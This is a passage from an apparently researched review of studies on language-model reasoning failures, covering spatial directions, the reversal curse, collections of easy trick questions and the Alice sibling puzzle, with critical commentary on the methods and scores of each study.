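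Pan and colleagues chose languages to cover different frames of reference. They class English, Spanish and German as favouring the relative frame, Chinese, Japanese and Korean as favouring the intrinsic frame, Arabic as absolute, and Thai as mixed. When they grouped the languages by how models performed, the three European languages formed one group, the three East Asian languages another, and Arabic and Thai a third.

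The researchers attribute this to how much text in each script the models saw in training. That is plausible, but their choice of languages can't separate the effect of script from that of frame of reference, because the three languages in the relative class all use the Latin alphabet and the three in the intrinsic class are all East Asian. Testing a language that uses the Latin alphabet and favours absolute directions would help distinguish the two explanations.

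Pan and colleagues also gave a sample of the questions to at least three native speakers of each language, who were not allowed to take notes. The speakers scored 0% on the viewpoint questions in all eight languages and about 41% on questions about how a scene changes after an action. The researchers conclude that such descriptions overload working memory in both people and models.

A result of exactly zero needs some caution, because the participants skipped some of the viewpoint questions and skipped questions counted as wrong. Some viewpoint questions in the full benchmark also have yes-or-no answers, which people would sometimes get right by guessing. The result may reflect people giving up as well as reasoning badly, and a repeat that let them sketch might give a very different result. Still, as long as people do this badly, a model's wrong answers to these questions are not common-sense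 failures.

### Searching a model for position and heading

Wrong answers about turning could mean that a model has no record of which way someone is facing, or that it has one and doesn't use it. An, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations*, looked inside two small models, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3 8B, with a method called probing. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers. A probe is a simple formula that tries to read a particular fact from these numbers. The researchers used a linear one,

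ŷ = Wh + b,

where h is the list of numbers from one layer and ŷ is the probe's estimate of the fact y, such as a person's final coordinates. They set W and b with the help of 2,000 examples for which they knew the right answer, and then tried the probe on 200 new questions. They measured its success as

R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²,

where ȳ is the average of the true values. A score of 1 means that the probe is always exactly right, and 0 means that it does no better than giving the average every time.

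When tested in English, the version of Qwen2.5 7B trained to follow instructions had a best score of 0.40 for a person's position after a series of moves, 0.37 for the relative positions of objects, and about zero for heading after a series of turns. The model's answers show a similar gap, with 62% correct on questions about moves but only 28% on those about turns, where guessing among the four headings gives 25%. An and colleagues conclude that the model doesn't appear to represent heading as a variable it can work with.

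A probe score of zero doesn't prove this, because a linear probe can only add up numbers with fixed weights. Suppose a model stored a heading as two numbers, each either +1 or −1. Equal signs mean north, opposite signs mean south, and all four combinations are equally common. Multiplying them would give the right heading every time, but no weighted sum would do better than guessing, so the probe would score zero. An and colleagues acknowledge that their method can miss information stored this way.

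Another result also complicates the conclusion. When the researchers switched off internal features linked to particular directions, accuracy on the questions about turns fell by 29%. This must be a relative fall, to around 20%, since accuracy had been at most 28%. The features evidently affect the answers, but the model was already close to guessing, so the fall doesn't show that the features carried the correct heading.

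A probe can also find information that a model fails to use. For Llama 3 8B, the probe's score for position was 0.39, about the same as for Qwen, yet the model answered only 2% of those questions correctly. That score is so low that the model was probably not answering in the required format. Changing the numbers inside a model and watching its answers gives better evidence that it uses the information. When An and colleagues replaced the numbers in Qwen's middle layers with those from a different position, its answers shifted towards that position.

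These findings all concern small models that had to answer in a single token. Gemini 3 Pro's perfect navigation scores mean that at least one large model can keep track of a heading, either in its internal numbers or in the steps it writes out. Outside researchers can't probe the model to find out which, because Google doesn't release its parameters.

### The same questions for people and models

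Claims that models fail at simple directions usually assume that people succeed. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, tested this assumption by giving the same everyday scenarios to 142 people and 46 models. In one scenario, a painting is north of Ali, who then turns around. Participants choose whether the painting is now north or south of Ali. It is still north, because turning around doesn't move either of them. Each question has two options, so guessing gives 50% accuracy.

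People were right 71% of the time. DeepSeek-R1 scored 90% and GPT-5.2 scored 87%, while Gemma 4 31B, the best model with public parameters after DeepSeek-R1, scored about the same as people. The errors of the smaller Gemma 4 12B looked most like people's. The table shows its log p(right) − log p(wrong), the same kind of measure that Li and colleagues used for the car wash. A positive number means the model favours the right answer.

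| Type of question | People right | Gemma 4 12B |
|---|---|---|
| Compass, nearby object such as a painting | 58% | −7.3 |
| Compass, distant place such as a city | 64% | −2.5 |
| Body-centred, nearby object | 67% | +1.3 |
| Body-centred, distant place | 75% | +4.5 |

People were only slightly better than chance on compass questions about nearby objects. Studdiford and Lupyan suggest that a painting brings to mind a room, where people rarely think in compass directions, while Chicago brings to mind a map. Someone who pictures the room may reason that what was in front of Ali is now behind, which is correct in a body-centred frame but wrong for the compass. GPT-4o made the opposite error on the grid, using fixed directions when the task called for body-centred ones.

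The study also covered causes and effects. When soup is on the stove and Ali turns the stove on, people and models correctly say that the soup gets warmer. When the soup is on the table, both often say the same. Both also tend to say that a wagon moves when Ali pushes on it while sitting inside. People were right 92% and 88% of the time in the two groups of questions where the expected change happens, and 79% and 70% of the time in the matching groups where a small change of wording prevents it. Gemma 4 12B dropped much further on the reworded questions, where it showed no clear preference for the right answer. The strongest models avoided many of the mistakes people made.

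Carelessness doesn't explain the human errors. The researchers tested a second group of 70 people and later repeated questions that participants had got wrong. They estimated that a wrong answer the first time made a wrong answer the second time about 3.8 times as likely. Some people also gave reasons for their wrong answers.

Some of these errors may come from how people read the question. With the stove turned on and coffee on the table, 79% correctly said that the coffee gets colder, but fewer than 1% said the same of stew. Almost everyone presumably knows that stew cools on a table, so people probably assumed that Ali turned on the stove to heat the stew, because there would otherwise be little reason to mention the stove. Most people make the same kind of cooperative assumption when they take the car in the car wash question to be at home. The official answer is correct if the question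 is read literally, but a model that disagrees with it is reading the question as nearly everyone else does.

### Do models merely match patterns?

Sensitivity to irrelevant details is not enough to show that models lack something people have, because people's answers also change with the object. People often argue that models only match patterns because their answers sometimes depend on whether the object is a painting or a city, while a system that really understood space would give the same answer for both. Cohn and Blackwell's remark about irrelevant wording is a version of this argument. But the same argument would imply that people aren't reasoning either, which few would accept.

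Studdiford and Lupyan go further and argue that everyday reasoning in both people and models is largely pattern matching. Their main evidence comes from attention heads, the parts of a language model that pass information between words. In Gemma 4 12B, some heads' effect on the answer changed mainly with content, such as a switch from "painting" to "mountain". Other heads' effect changed mainly with the abstract relation, such as a switch from "north" to "south", so the model represents relations to some extent. But switching off the content heads made the model's answers much less like people's, while switching off the relation heads had less effect than switching off heads at random. The pattern held across 15 models.

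This finding is good evidence about how these models come to make human-like errors. It is weaker evidence about people, because the researchers couldn't examine their brains in the same way, and two systems can make the same mistakes for different reasons. The finding is also partly to be expected, because people's scores varied with the content of the questions, and only parts of the model that respond to content could reproduce that variation. It also doesn't show that models will always be limited in this way, since the most accurate models in the study were among the less human-like.

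The results matter for supervision because people are less able to correct a model's errors when they make the same ones, and this happens even on simple compass questions that people might be expected to get right. If a model tells a user that the painting is now south of Ali, the user may make the same mistake and so fail to correct it. About four in ten human answers to such questions were wrong.

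## Facts and relations learned in only one direction

The questions about lakes, grids and paintings stated every fact the model needed. Models can also fail when they have to recall a fact from training in the reverse direction. In 2023, GPT-4 named Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother, but failed to name Tom Cruise when asked who Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son was. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) reported this case in *The Reversal Curse*, which gave the failure its name.

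### Invented celebrities and real ones

The Cruise example alone doesn't show what went wrong, because outsiders don't know which sentences about the family were in GPT-4's training data. Berglund and colleagues therefore used invented facts, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". They wrote 30 facts with the name first, 30 with the description first and 30 in both orders, and added paraphrases that kept the order. They then fine-tuned GPT-3 on these sentences, that is, continued its training on them, and asked it about the facts in new words.

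When the question followed the order of the training sentences, the largest GPT-3 model gave the right name for 96.7% of the descriptions and the right description for 50.0% of the names (a long description is harder to reproduce exactly). When the question reversed that order, the figures were 0.1% and 0.0%.

A model could have learned something about the reverse direction without being able to produce the right name. To check, the researchers compared the probability that each model assigned to the right name with the probability it assigned to a random name from the same set. They found no detectable difference in any of the 12 trained models, three at each of four sizes.

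The training data included 30 facts stated in both orders to show the model that such statements can be reversed, but this didn't help with the other facts. Changing the training settings, using a larger set of 40,000 sentences and switching to Llama models didn't help either.

The test on real people covered 1,000 celebrities. GPT-4 could name their parents 79% of the time, which gave 1,573 parent-child pairs. When asked for a child of each of these parents, it named the celebrity in at least one of ten attempts for only 33% of the pairs. The comparable figure for naming parents is 100%, not 79%, because the 1,573 pairs include only parents GPT-4 had named.

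OpenAI may have trained GPT-4 to avoid revealing personal information, which could have lowered the second figure. But Llama-1 models without such training also did much better at naming the parent than the child. Berglund and colleagues still call this part of their evidence tentative because they couldn't see the training data.

### Why next-word training works in one direction

The simplest case is a model that looks at one word and predicts the next. It has a score s(y | x) for each word y that might follow x, and turns the scores into probabilities:

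p(y | x) = exp s(y | x) / Σ exp s(z | x),

where the sum runs over all words z in the vocabulary. Suppose that there are 1,000 words and every score starts at zero, so every word has a probability of 0.1%. The model now trains on the text "A B". Training lowers −log p(B | A), and one step of size η has these effects:

- s(B | A) rises by η(1 − p(B | A)).
- s(C | A) falls by η p(C | A) for every other word C.
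- All the scores for words that follow B stay the same.

With η = 1, the first step raises p(B | A) from 0.1% to about 0.27%, and further steps move it toward 100%. But p(A | B) stays at 0.1%, because the training loss contains no score for a word after B. Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2026) prove this result in *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse*. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) reaches a similar result for another simplified model, in which the weights that should hold the reverse relation end up at zero.

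In a full-sized model, many words share the same parameters, so training on "A is B" could also change what the model predicts after B. Berglund and colleagues point out that it would make sense for this change to store something about A. But the update is aimed only at making B more probable after A, not at helping the model recall A from B later. The proofs therefore show that a model need not learn the reverse, and GPT-3, with scores near zero, didn't.

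### Why a fact in the prompt is different

Berglund and colleagues also put the invented facts into the prompt, after three worked examples. GPT-3 then reversed 97% to 100% of them, and its smallest version did about as well as its largest.

When "A is B" appears in the prompt, a model asked about B only has to find the matching name there and repeat it. The model gets plenty of practice at this from ordinary text, because writers often return to people they have already mentioned, in all sorts of orders. The skill also works for names the model has never seen before. When the statement is not in the prompt, the model has to recall A from its parameters. That requires a link from B to that particular name, which training may never have created.

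### How newer models do

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models without search or other tools on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, such as that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. A direct question asks for the part of the fact that the article mentions second, and a reverse question asks for the part it mentions first.

Without reasoning, GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of the facts on direct questions and 74% on reverse questions. Reasoning added 12 points to the direct score and 19 to the reverse score, which narrowed the gap from 9 points to 2. Twelve of the 13 models did worse on reverse questions when they answered without reasoning.

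These scores cover only facts that a model could complete in their original context. That check tests facts in the direct order, so it could favour direct questions. The effect must be small for GPT-5, which passed the check on at least 95% of the facts.

A gap of 9 points is far smaller than the one Berglund and colleagues found with GPT-4, but comparing the two tests doesn't measure progress between releases because they use different kinds of facts. Celebrities' parents appear in print mostly because of their children, while many Wikipedia facts probably occur in both orders somewhere in the training data.

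Calderon and colleagues also offered the answers as multiple choice, and reverse questions were then no harder than direct ones. They conclude that models hold the association in both directions and merely fail to recall it. A simpler explanation is that when Oasis is among the options, the model can start from the band and recall where it first played, which requires only the forward link. Reasoning may help similarly, since a model can list a few candidate bands and check each one forwards. Calderon and colleagues think that reasoning mainly helps a model find facts it has stored, and both explanations could be partly right.

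A stricter test of newer models has to control the order in which they see each fact. Jeon and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5 4B, released in 2026, on parent-child pairs stated in only one direction. The model scored at least 99% in that direction and between 1% and 3% in the other. They describe it as a reasoning-oriented model and infer that such models don't automatically escape the reversal curse. But they limited each answer to 32 tokens, which left almost no room to reason. The result shows that fine-tuning still produces the asymmetry, but leaves open whether reasoning can overcome it.

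The evidence on the best current models is thin. The newest models Calderon and colleagues tested, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3, came out in late 2025, and no study described here compared the same reverse questions with and without search. Search should help a lot because it puts the fact into the prompt, but it has to find the right page, and an obscure parent's name may be a poor search term.

### Restating facts and reversing text

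Stating each fact in both orders can work for those facts, but a person or program has to write the new sentences, and the benefit doesn't spread to other facts. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, trained a small model from scratch on 20,000 artificial facts, with 19,800 stated in both directions and 200 in only one. With ordinary next-word training, the model got almost none of those 200 right in reverse.

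In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) used a program to reverse the training text. In one version, the program reverses the word order but keeps names intact, so "Ann Lee lives in New York" becomes "New York in lives Ann Lee". In another, it cuts the text into random segments and reverses their order. The model trains on both the original and the reversed text, which doubles the number of tokens. The table gives results for a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters, fine-tuned on text about invented people.

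| Fine-tuning text | Name first in training, asked for the name | Description first in training, asked for the description |
|---|---|---|
| Original only | 0.0% | 4.0% |
| With reversed copies, names intact | 89.7% | 6.0% |
| With reversed copies, random segments | 99.0% | 70.0% |

This method does not require anyone to rewrite facts by hand, so in that respect it is closer to a general fix than a targeted one. But it still has to reverse each fact, and the results are best when the reversed text keeps the wanted answer intact.

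Recall also depends on the order of the text a model learned from. On artificial biographies, a model trained with names intact could give a person's full name from the other details in 99.0% of cases, but when asked for only the surname it succeeded in just 0.3%, because it needed to produce the first name before it could produce the surname. It could almost never name the person from a date of birth alone.

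Reverse training helped much less with real-world knowledge. Golovneva and colleagues trained models with 1.4 billion parameters from scratch, using equal computation for ordinary and reverse training. When asked for the celebrity child of a given parent, the ordinary model was right on the first attempt in 0.9% of cases and the best reverse-trained model in 3.6%. Their claim that the method "minimized the reversal curse on real-world knowledge" is too generous for a score of 3.6%.

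The same reverse-trained model's score fell from 1.6% to 0.8% on the forward question, and its average across nine standard tests fell from 49.4% to 47.6%. Using random segments limited the drop in the average to 0.6 points, but only 1.6% of the answers about celebrity children were right.

### Filling in blanks

A model can also learn to predict missing words from the text on both sides. If training hides the name in "Daphne Barrington is the director", the model must infer the name from the description, as a reverse question requires. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) found early evidence that the training method matters. GLM, a model trained partly by filling in blanks, got about 80% of reversed names right, while Llama got none right.

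Coda-Forno and colleagues trained Gemma 3 4B, an ordinary left-to-right model, on each sentence first with some words hidden and then in full. Its score on reversed facts about invented celebrities rose from nearly zero to 45.0%. BERT, an older model built for filling in blanks, reached 86.4%. The training data included the reverse of other facts, but not of these. When the researchers hid other words but never the first name, both models fell to 0%. The gain therefore depends on making the model predict that name from the rest of the sentence.

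Diffusion language models use this kind of training to generate whole texts, filling in a row of blanks over several rounds in no fixed order. In *Large Language Diffusion Models*, by Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2025), a diffusion model called LLaDA and GPT-4o had to supply the line before or after a given line of a poem. LLaDA was right more often than GPT-4o for the previous line (42.4% against 34.3%) but far less often for the next line (48.8% against 82.7%), which left it with a much smaller gap between the two directions.

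LLaDA also can't use the standard method of saving its calculations for earlier words, which speeds up ordinary models. Nie and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that diffusion models need 16 times as much computation as ordinary models to predict text equally well, but they argue that this measure is a poor guide to performance on tasks. On tasks, LLaDA kept up with left-to-right models they had trained themselves. *Improved Large Language Diffusion Models* (2026) acknowledges that LLaDA remained behind strong left-to-right models such as Qwen2.5 and presents a better successor.

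Even this training removes only part of the asymmetry. In the experiment where Qwen3.5 scored at most 3% in reverse, Jeon and colleagues also tested two diffusion models, which scored between 44% and 54%. They argue that filling in blanks doesn't fully explain why these models do better. A blank at the start of "___ is B" teaches the model to find A when B comes after it, but in the reverse question B comes before the answer.

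One explanation for correct reversed answers is that the model stores the link from B to A without regard to position, and uses position only to select which words in the text to use. Researchers tested this in a tiny model by changing how it represents word position. When position was part of what each word contributed to the answer, only 11.5% of reversed answers were right. When position affected only which words the model selected, the score was 43.1% with one common method and 99.8% with another.

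Coda-Forno and colleagues examined the internal numbers of their trained models and found that a fact and its reverse were no closer to each other than to other facts. They conclude that the models had stored two separate entries rather than one fact that works in both directions. This fits the explanation by Jeon and colleagues, in which the link from B to A works in any position but is separate from the link from A to B. As with the search for headings, measuring closeness could have missed a more complicated connection.

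### Parents and children

"Parent of" and "child of" are converse relations, so anyone who knows that Ben is Ann's parent also knows that Ann is Ben's child. In *DiffER*, He, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested whether LLaDA makes this inference. They trained each version of the model on 1,513 child-parent pairs using one of four forms of question, then tested it on all four.

| Question form in training | Who is A's parent? (answer: B) | Whose child is A? (answer: B) | Whose parent is B? (answer: A) | Who is B's child? (answer: A) |
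|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's parent is whom? | 92% | 24% | 25% | 47% |
| A is whose child? | 6% | 83% | 13% | 0.3% |
| B is whose parent? | 10% | 14% | 83% | 20% |
| B's child is whom? | 48% | 1% | 12% | 95% |

In the first row, accuracy falls from 92% to 24% on "Whose child is A?", even though the given name and the answer are the same as in training. The model does better, at 47%, on "Who is B's child?", which reverses the direction but keeps a similar sentence pattern. The last row shows the same thing. A change of wording can therefore lower accuracy more than a change of direction, so a low score on a converse question isn't by itself evidence of the reversal curse.

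The scoring makes the results look somewhat worse because it accepted only exact matches, so a natural answer to "Whose child is A?", such as "B's", would be marked wrong.

He and colleagues then trained the model to treat names as single units, and added 200 pairs in reverse and 200 examples explaining how "parent" and "child" are related. The score for "Who is B's child?" rose from 46.7% to 49.8%, and the score for "Whose child is A?" from 24.5% to 28.1%. As with the artificial facts, explaining the relation for some pairs helped little with the rest. But these results come from one mid-sized diffusion model that had to recall the names from training, so they are weak evidence about whether the leading chatbots confuse parents with children.

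### Causes, effects and the sign of a change

The order in which a text mentions events may also mislead a model about causes. Stories usually tell events in the order they happened, so a model could easily learn to treat the first event mentioned as the cause. Given "The streets were wet. It had rained", such a model would conclude that the wet streets caused the rain.

Song and colleagues report that models are highly sensitive to the order in which they receive information, and that one reason may be that each word can draw only on the words before it. This makes the error plausible but doesn't show that it happens. The experiments on the reversal curse don't show whether it happens either, because they test names and descriptions. Berglund and colleagues list implications of the form "X implies Y" among the relations still to be tested.

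A direct experiment would describe pairs of invented events, each pair once with the cause first and once with the effect first. Because the events are invented, the model couldn't rely on training data about rain. A model that infers the cause from the order in which the events are mentioned would change its answer between the two versions.

A model can also identify cause and effect correctly but get the sign of the effect wrong, reporting a rise instead of a fall. Studdiford and Lupyan's stove questions test this. People and models often answered that the soup on the table gets warmer, probably because stoves are usually associated with hot soup. If so, training on reversed text wouldn't help, because "stove" and "warmer" appear together in either order.

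### Do people have the same problem?

People also find some things harder to recall backwards. Berglund and colleagues give the alphabet and poems as examples, and cite several psychological studies that found this effect. In one, from 1995, Li and Lewandowsky found that changes to the visual and spatial features of the material affected backward recall but not forward recall, which suggests that the two work differently.

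Such studies typically ask people to repeat a short list, such as a series of digits. This is not much like learning who directed a film, but it is more relevant to the tests with poems and songs. Golovneva and colleagues report that GPT-4 could give the line that follows "Gave proof through the night that our flag was still there" in the US national anthem, but got the line before "O say does that star-spangled banner yet wave" wrong, although both questions are about the same pair of lines. Many Americans would probably have to sing the verse from the start to find the earlier line, so a model's failure on this question without reasoning is little evidence that it lacks common sense.

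Daphne Barrington is one of the invented celebrities. Someone who has read thirty times that she directed a certain film would very probably do better than chance when asked who directed it. Berglund and colleagues know of no human effect as stark as the one they found in models, but they didn't test people, so the size of the difference between people and models is unknown.

Even there, the models mainly fail at recall. They can reverse a fact when it is in the prompt, so they can apply the rule that most adults would consider obvious. A wrong answer about Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son also doesn't meet the definition of a common-sense failure, because most adults have never heard of her. Users can easily misread this failure to recall a fact in one direction. If a model responds that it doesn't know who her son is, the user may reasonably conclude that it has no information about the family.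 Asking who Tom Cruise's mother is would show otherwise, but only someone who already suspects the answer would think to ask.

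## Collections of easy questions, and the same questions reworded

The tests so far each examine one kind of failure. Tang tried to catalogue many kinds at once with BrainBench, which contains the boat question. Its 100 questions cover 20 kinds of trap, five questions each. A trap is anything in a question that makes a wrong answer look obvious, such as a short distance. Tang found the traps in earlier tests, online compilations of AI mistakes and exploratory trials.

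### Twenty kinds of trap

Tang sorts the traps into four groups. The table shows the average accuracy of the eight models in the study, calculated from Tang's figures for the 20 kinds. The physical example comes from BrainBench, and the other three are well-known puzzles of the same type.

| Group | Kinds of trap | Example | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical | Something has to come along; broken device; wrong conditions for a test; self-defeating action; wrong vantage point | My internet is down. Should I google the troubleshooting steps or call the provider? (Call) | 55% |
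| Linguistic | False premise; scope of a word; hints and sarcasm; misleading framing; answer stated in the question; negations and exceptions | A farmer has ten sheep, and all but three run away. How many are left? (Three) | 62% |
| Logical | Keeping track of a changed state; action that comes too late; counting; rapid growth; circular dependency | Lily pads double daily and fill a pond on day 30. When is it half full? (Day 29) | 82% |
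| Social and pragmatic | Unstated assumptions; irrelevant detail; mistaken ideas about physics; means that don't serve the goal | A driver without headlights sees a man in black on an unlit road. How? (It's daytime) | 68% |

Mistaken ideas about physics are oddly placed in the social group, and hints and sarcasm in the linguistic one. Moving these to more natural groups would still leave the physical group with the lowest average and the logical group with the highest.

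The models did best on questions about rapid growth, at 95%. Tang suggests that they had seen many classic examples in training, such as the lily pads. They did worst on two physical traps, at 40% each. In one, something has to come along on the trip, like the boat. In the other, you can't see the thing in question from the suggested vantage point. Checking your own brake lights from the driver's seat would be an example.

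### How far to trust the scores

Overall accuracy ranged from 39.7% for GPT-4o to 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.6 with extended thinking. GPT-4o was never right on either of the two hardest traps, whereas a model that guessed between walking and sailing would be right about half the time. This suggests that something in the questions led GPT-4o to the wrong answers, although Tang describes the 40% average on these two traps as near chance.

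Consistency was between 6 and 16 percentage points lower than accuracy. Claude Haiku 4.5 was more accurate than GPT-5.4 (74.3% against 70.7%) but less consistent (58.0% against 63.0%).

Extended thinking added 3.3 points to GPT-5.4's accuracy and 3.0 to that of Claude Opus 4.6. Both models gained most on hints and sarcasm, by 26.7 and 33.3 points respectively. But GPT-5.4 lost 26.7 points on physics, and Claude lost 20 on the scope of words. Tang calls this the "overthinking paradox" and suggests that a model may start with the right answer and then change it to a wrong one as it continues reasoning.

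There is too little data to establish this. The number of responses suggests three runs per question, not ten. That gives 15 answers per trap, so each answer is worth 6.7 points, and the losses of 26.7 and 20 points come from four and three answers. Thinking also lowered the two models' scores on different traps. GPT-5.4 gained 13.3 points on the scope of words, where Claude lost 20, and Claude's score on physics didn't change. Even the overall gains were only nine or ten answers out of 300.

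Another language model graded the answers. Tang mentions checking this judge against human annotators but doesn't say how often they agreed. Li and colleagues show that grading instructions can mislead such a judge. They had GPT-5.4 grade answers to their everyday scenarios, including versions without the hidden requirement. When the instructions still described the requirement, GPT-5.4 marked 95 of 96 correct answers to those versions as wrong. It made no mistakes in 480 gradings when the instructions gave only the question, the correct answer and the response. Tang's judge compared each response with the correct answer to that question, so BrainBench probably avoids this problem.

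The lack of a human baseline matters most for three questions that no model ever answered correctly. These may expose a weakness that all eight models share, or the official answers may be wrong or disputable. Asking a few dozen people the same three questions would help show which explanation is right.

Tang also translated the questions into Chinese. Average accuracy fell only from 66.6% to 64.0%, so English wording can't be the main cause of the failures. Claude Opus 4.6 without extended thinking rose from 77.3% to 83.3%, the highest score in either language.

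### Other ways to sort the failures

Two years earlier, Williams and Huckle (2024) put together 30 questions in *Easy Problems That LLMs Get Wrong*. They sorted the questions by type of task (altered puzzles, spatial arrangement, relations between people or things, counting, language, and popular science), whereas Tang sorted by the mistake a question is likely to cause. The boat question, which illustrates one of Tang's hardest traps, doesn't clearly fit any of the six types. BrainBench has no category for left and right, which the older collection covers. When asked whether Edinburgh is to the left or right of someone in London who faces west, GPT-4 Turbo answered left, "as it is located to the north of London," although north is to the right of someone facing west.

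GPT-4 Turbo scored highest of seven models, at 38% (95% confidence interval 23% to 55%). The interval is wide because there were only 30 questions. Williams and Huckle graded the answers themselves and gave partial credit for sound reasoning, so the score is not simply the share of correct answers.

The survey by Song and colleagues classifies failures by the kind of reasoning involved (intuitive, formal, or about acting in the physical world) and by the type of failure. A failure can be fundamental to how models work, limited to one field of application, or a lack of robustness, where small changes to a question change the result. The boat question could equally count as physical reasoning or as a failure of what psychologists call inhibitory control, the ability to suppress a habitual response when the situation calls for another.

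The same mistake can fall under several headings, so the number of kinds in a catalogue is a poor guide to how many separate weaknesses models have. One training change might correct several of Tang's 20 kinds, or only some of the questions within one. Robustness is a more useful idea here because researchers can test it directly by changing a question without changing its logic.

### Alice's brother

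Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026) did this with a single puzzle in *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*. Alice has N brothers and M sisters, and the model has to say how many sisters her brother has. If all the children have the same parents, the answer is M + 1, because his sisters are Alice's M sisters and Alice herself. The number of brothers makes no difference. With 3 brothers and 6 sisters, the answer is 7, and a model that leaves Alice out will answer 6.

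The researchers used four pairs of numbers, none above 7, and asked each version at least 30 times. GPT-4 got almost every run right with one pair and almost every run wrong with another. They ran each of its versions 60 times, so the standard error of a score is at most

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 60) ≈ 6.5 percentage points,

and chance can't explain a swing of nearly 100. GPT-4's average of 48% conceals this, because it suggests a model that is right about half the time on any version. GPT-4o averaged 58.9% and Claude 3 Opus 50.7%, with similar swings. Most of the other models without reasoning training stayed below 40%, and some were never right.

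To find out which step goes wrong, Nezhurina and colleagues kept the opening sentence and changed the question. They asked how many brothers Alice's sister has (N), how many siblings Alice has (N + M), and how many girls there are in total (M + 1). Models that had failed the original did well on all three, and the swings in accuracy mostly disappeared. These models could therefore read the numbers, add them, and count Alice as a girl.

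The researchers conclude that the models fail to recognize the structure that all versions share. The controls support this, but none of them requires the model to look at the family from the brother's position, so the mistakes could also come from that step. The tests of left and right showed that models often have trouble with a change of viewpoint. This difficulty would explain the low averages, but not why the result depends on the numbers, which nobody seems to have explained well yet.

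### When the puzzle becomes public

The puzzle became public in May 2024. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released the next month, answered it correctly almost every time, even when Bob replaced Alice. But it did badly on a similar, still unpublished version with both Alice and Bob. The researchers suspect that the public puzzle was in the model's training data.

To test whether contamination could produce this pattern, they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on examples of the original puzzle. The model's score rose from near zero to near 100% on most versions of that puzzle, and it did well when Bob replaced Alice. It still failed on the version with both children. The fine-tuning was therefore a targeted fix in the sense used here, though anyone who tested only the original puzzle would have thought it was a general one.

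This shows that contamination can have such an effect, but not that it did in Claude's case. A month leaves little time to add a new puzzle to a model's training, but sibling puzzles existed before May 2024. Williams and Huckle's collection, which they tested in April, includes one about a girl called Sally, who has three brothers, each with two sisters. GPT-4 Turbo answered that Sally has two sisters, but she has one.

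To reduce the risk of contamination, Nezhurina and colleagues tested reasoning models on newer versions, one of which replaces brothers and sisters with friends. The table compares accuracy on this version with scores on MATH-500, a set of competition-style mathematics problems.

| Reasoning model | MATH-500 | Friends version |
|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B | 89.0% | 69.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 58.8% |
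| o1-mini | 90.0% | 52.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 94.5% | 53.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 94.3% | 0.3% |

Reasoning models did much better than ordinary ones. On average across the friends version and two harder puzzles, even the largest ordinary models scored well below 20%, while most reasoning models with about 32 billion parameters scored between 30% and 60%. But the reasoning models' scores still varied widely when only the numbers changed. The model in the last row solved nearly all the competition problems but almost none of the easy ones.

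OpenAI's o1-preview and o3-mini scored above 70% on average, and their scores varied only slightly. Nezhurina and colleagues can't rule out contamination for these models, because OpenAI doesn't publish its training data. o3-mini, from early 2025, was the newest leading model they tested, so the results may not apply to the models of late 2026.

Earlier conversation may also affect an answer. Pedro (2025), in *Easy Problems That LLMs Get Wrong and The problem with Multiturn conversations*, gave the Sally puzzle to the voice version of GPT-4o. The model answered incorrectly after an exchange of greetings and correctly when the puzzle came first. Each version was run only once, so the difference could easily be chance, but anyone could repeat the comparison a hundred times with little effort.

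### Irrelevant sentences

GSM-Symbolic, a test that Mirzadeh and colleagues published in 2024, changes the numbers in problems from GSM8K, a widely used set of school word problems. It also includes problems with an added sentence that sounds relevant but doesn't affect the answer. For example, the sentence might say that some of the apples in a counting problem are small, which can lead a model to subtract them.

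Researchers often cite GSM-Symbolic as evidence that models depend on a problem's surface details. Nezhurina and colleagues argue that the part that changes the numbers gives no conclusive evidence that strong models break down on simple problems, and that GPT-4o and even the small Llama 3 8B handled the new versions well. The Alice puzzle produced much larger swings, but it is only one puzzle with a few variants, a limitation they acknowledge.

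Newer experiments suggest that the effect of an irrelevant detail depends on what it is. In some scenarios, Li and colleagues added a clause irrelevant to the choice, for example that a couch has a light grey cover. Across ten models, mostly from 2025 and 2026, this changed the results by at most 2.3 percentage points.

Irrelevant numbers seem to do more harm. The tasks in the collection by Wu and colleagues are impossible, but they include numbers that make a calculation seem appropriate. The more of these numbers a question contained, the less often the 12 models avoided the trap, for all four types of trap. The researchers write that every additional number makes things worse, but they compared different questions, and those with more numbers may also have been harder in other ways. Adding numbers one at a time to the same question would show whether the numbers themselves are the cause.

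### Altered riddles

Changing a famous riddle is another way to test whether a model answers the question it was asked. In the Monty Hall problem, a contestant picks one of three doors, and the host, who knows where the prize is, opens another door with no prize behind it. The contestant should switch to the remaining door, because the first choice has a 1/3 chance of being right, so switching wins 2/3 of the time.

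Williams and Huckle altered the Monty Hall problem by removing the step that makes switching worthwhile. The host opens no door and only asks whether the contestant wants door 2 instead of door 1. Each door has a 1/3 chance of hiding the prize, so switching doesn't help. Claude 3 Opus identified the question as the Monty Hall problem and answered that switching is always better. Many adults get the original wrong, but the altered version is much easier, at least for someone who has never heard of the original.

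Another question was which is heaviest: one pound of feathers, one pound of water, three pounds of air or two pounds of bricks. GPT-4 Turbo chose the bricks. The traditional riddle compares a pound of feathers with a pound of something heavy, so people who know it expect the weights to be equal. GPT-4 Turbo evidently didn't treat the weights as equal, but it still missed the correct answer, the three pounds of air.

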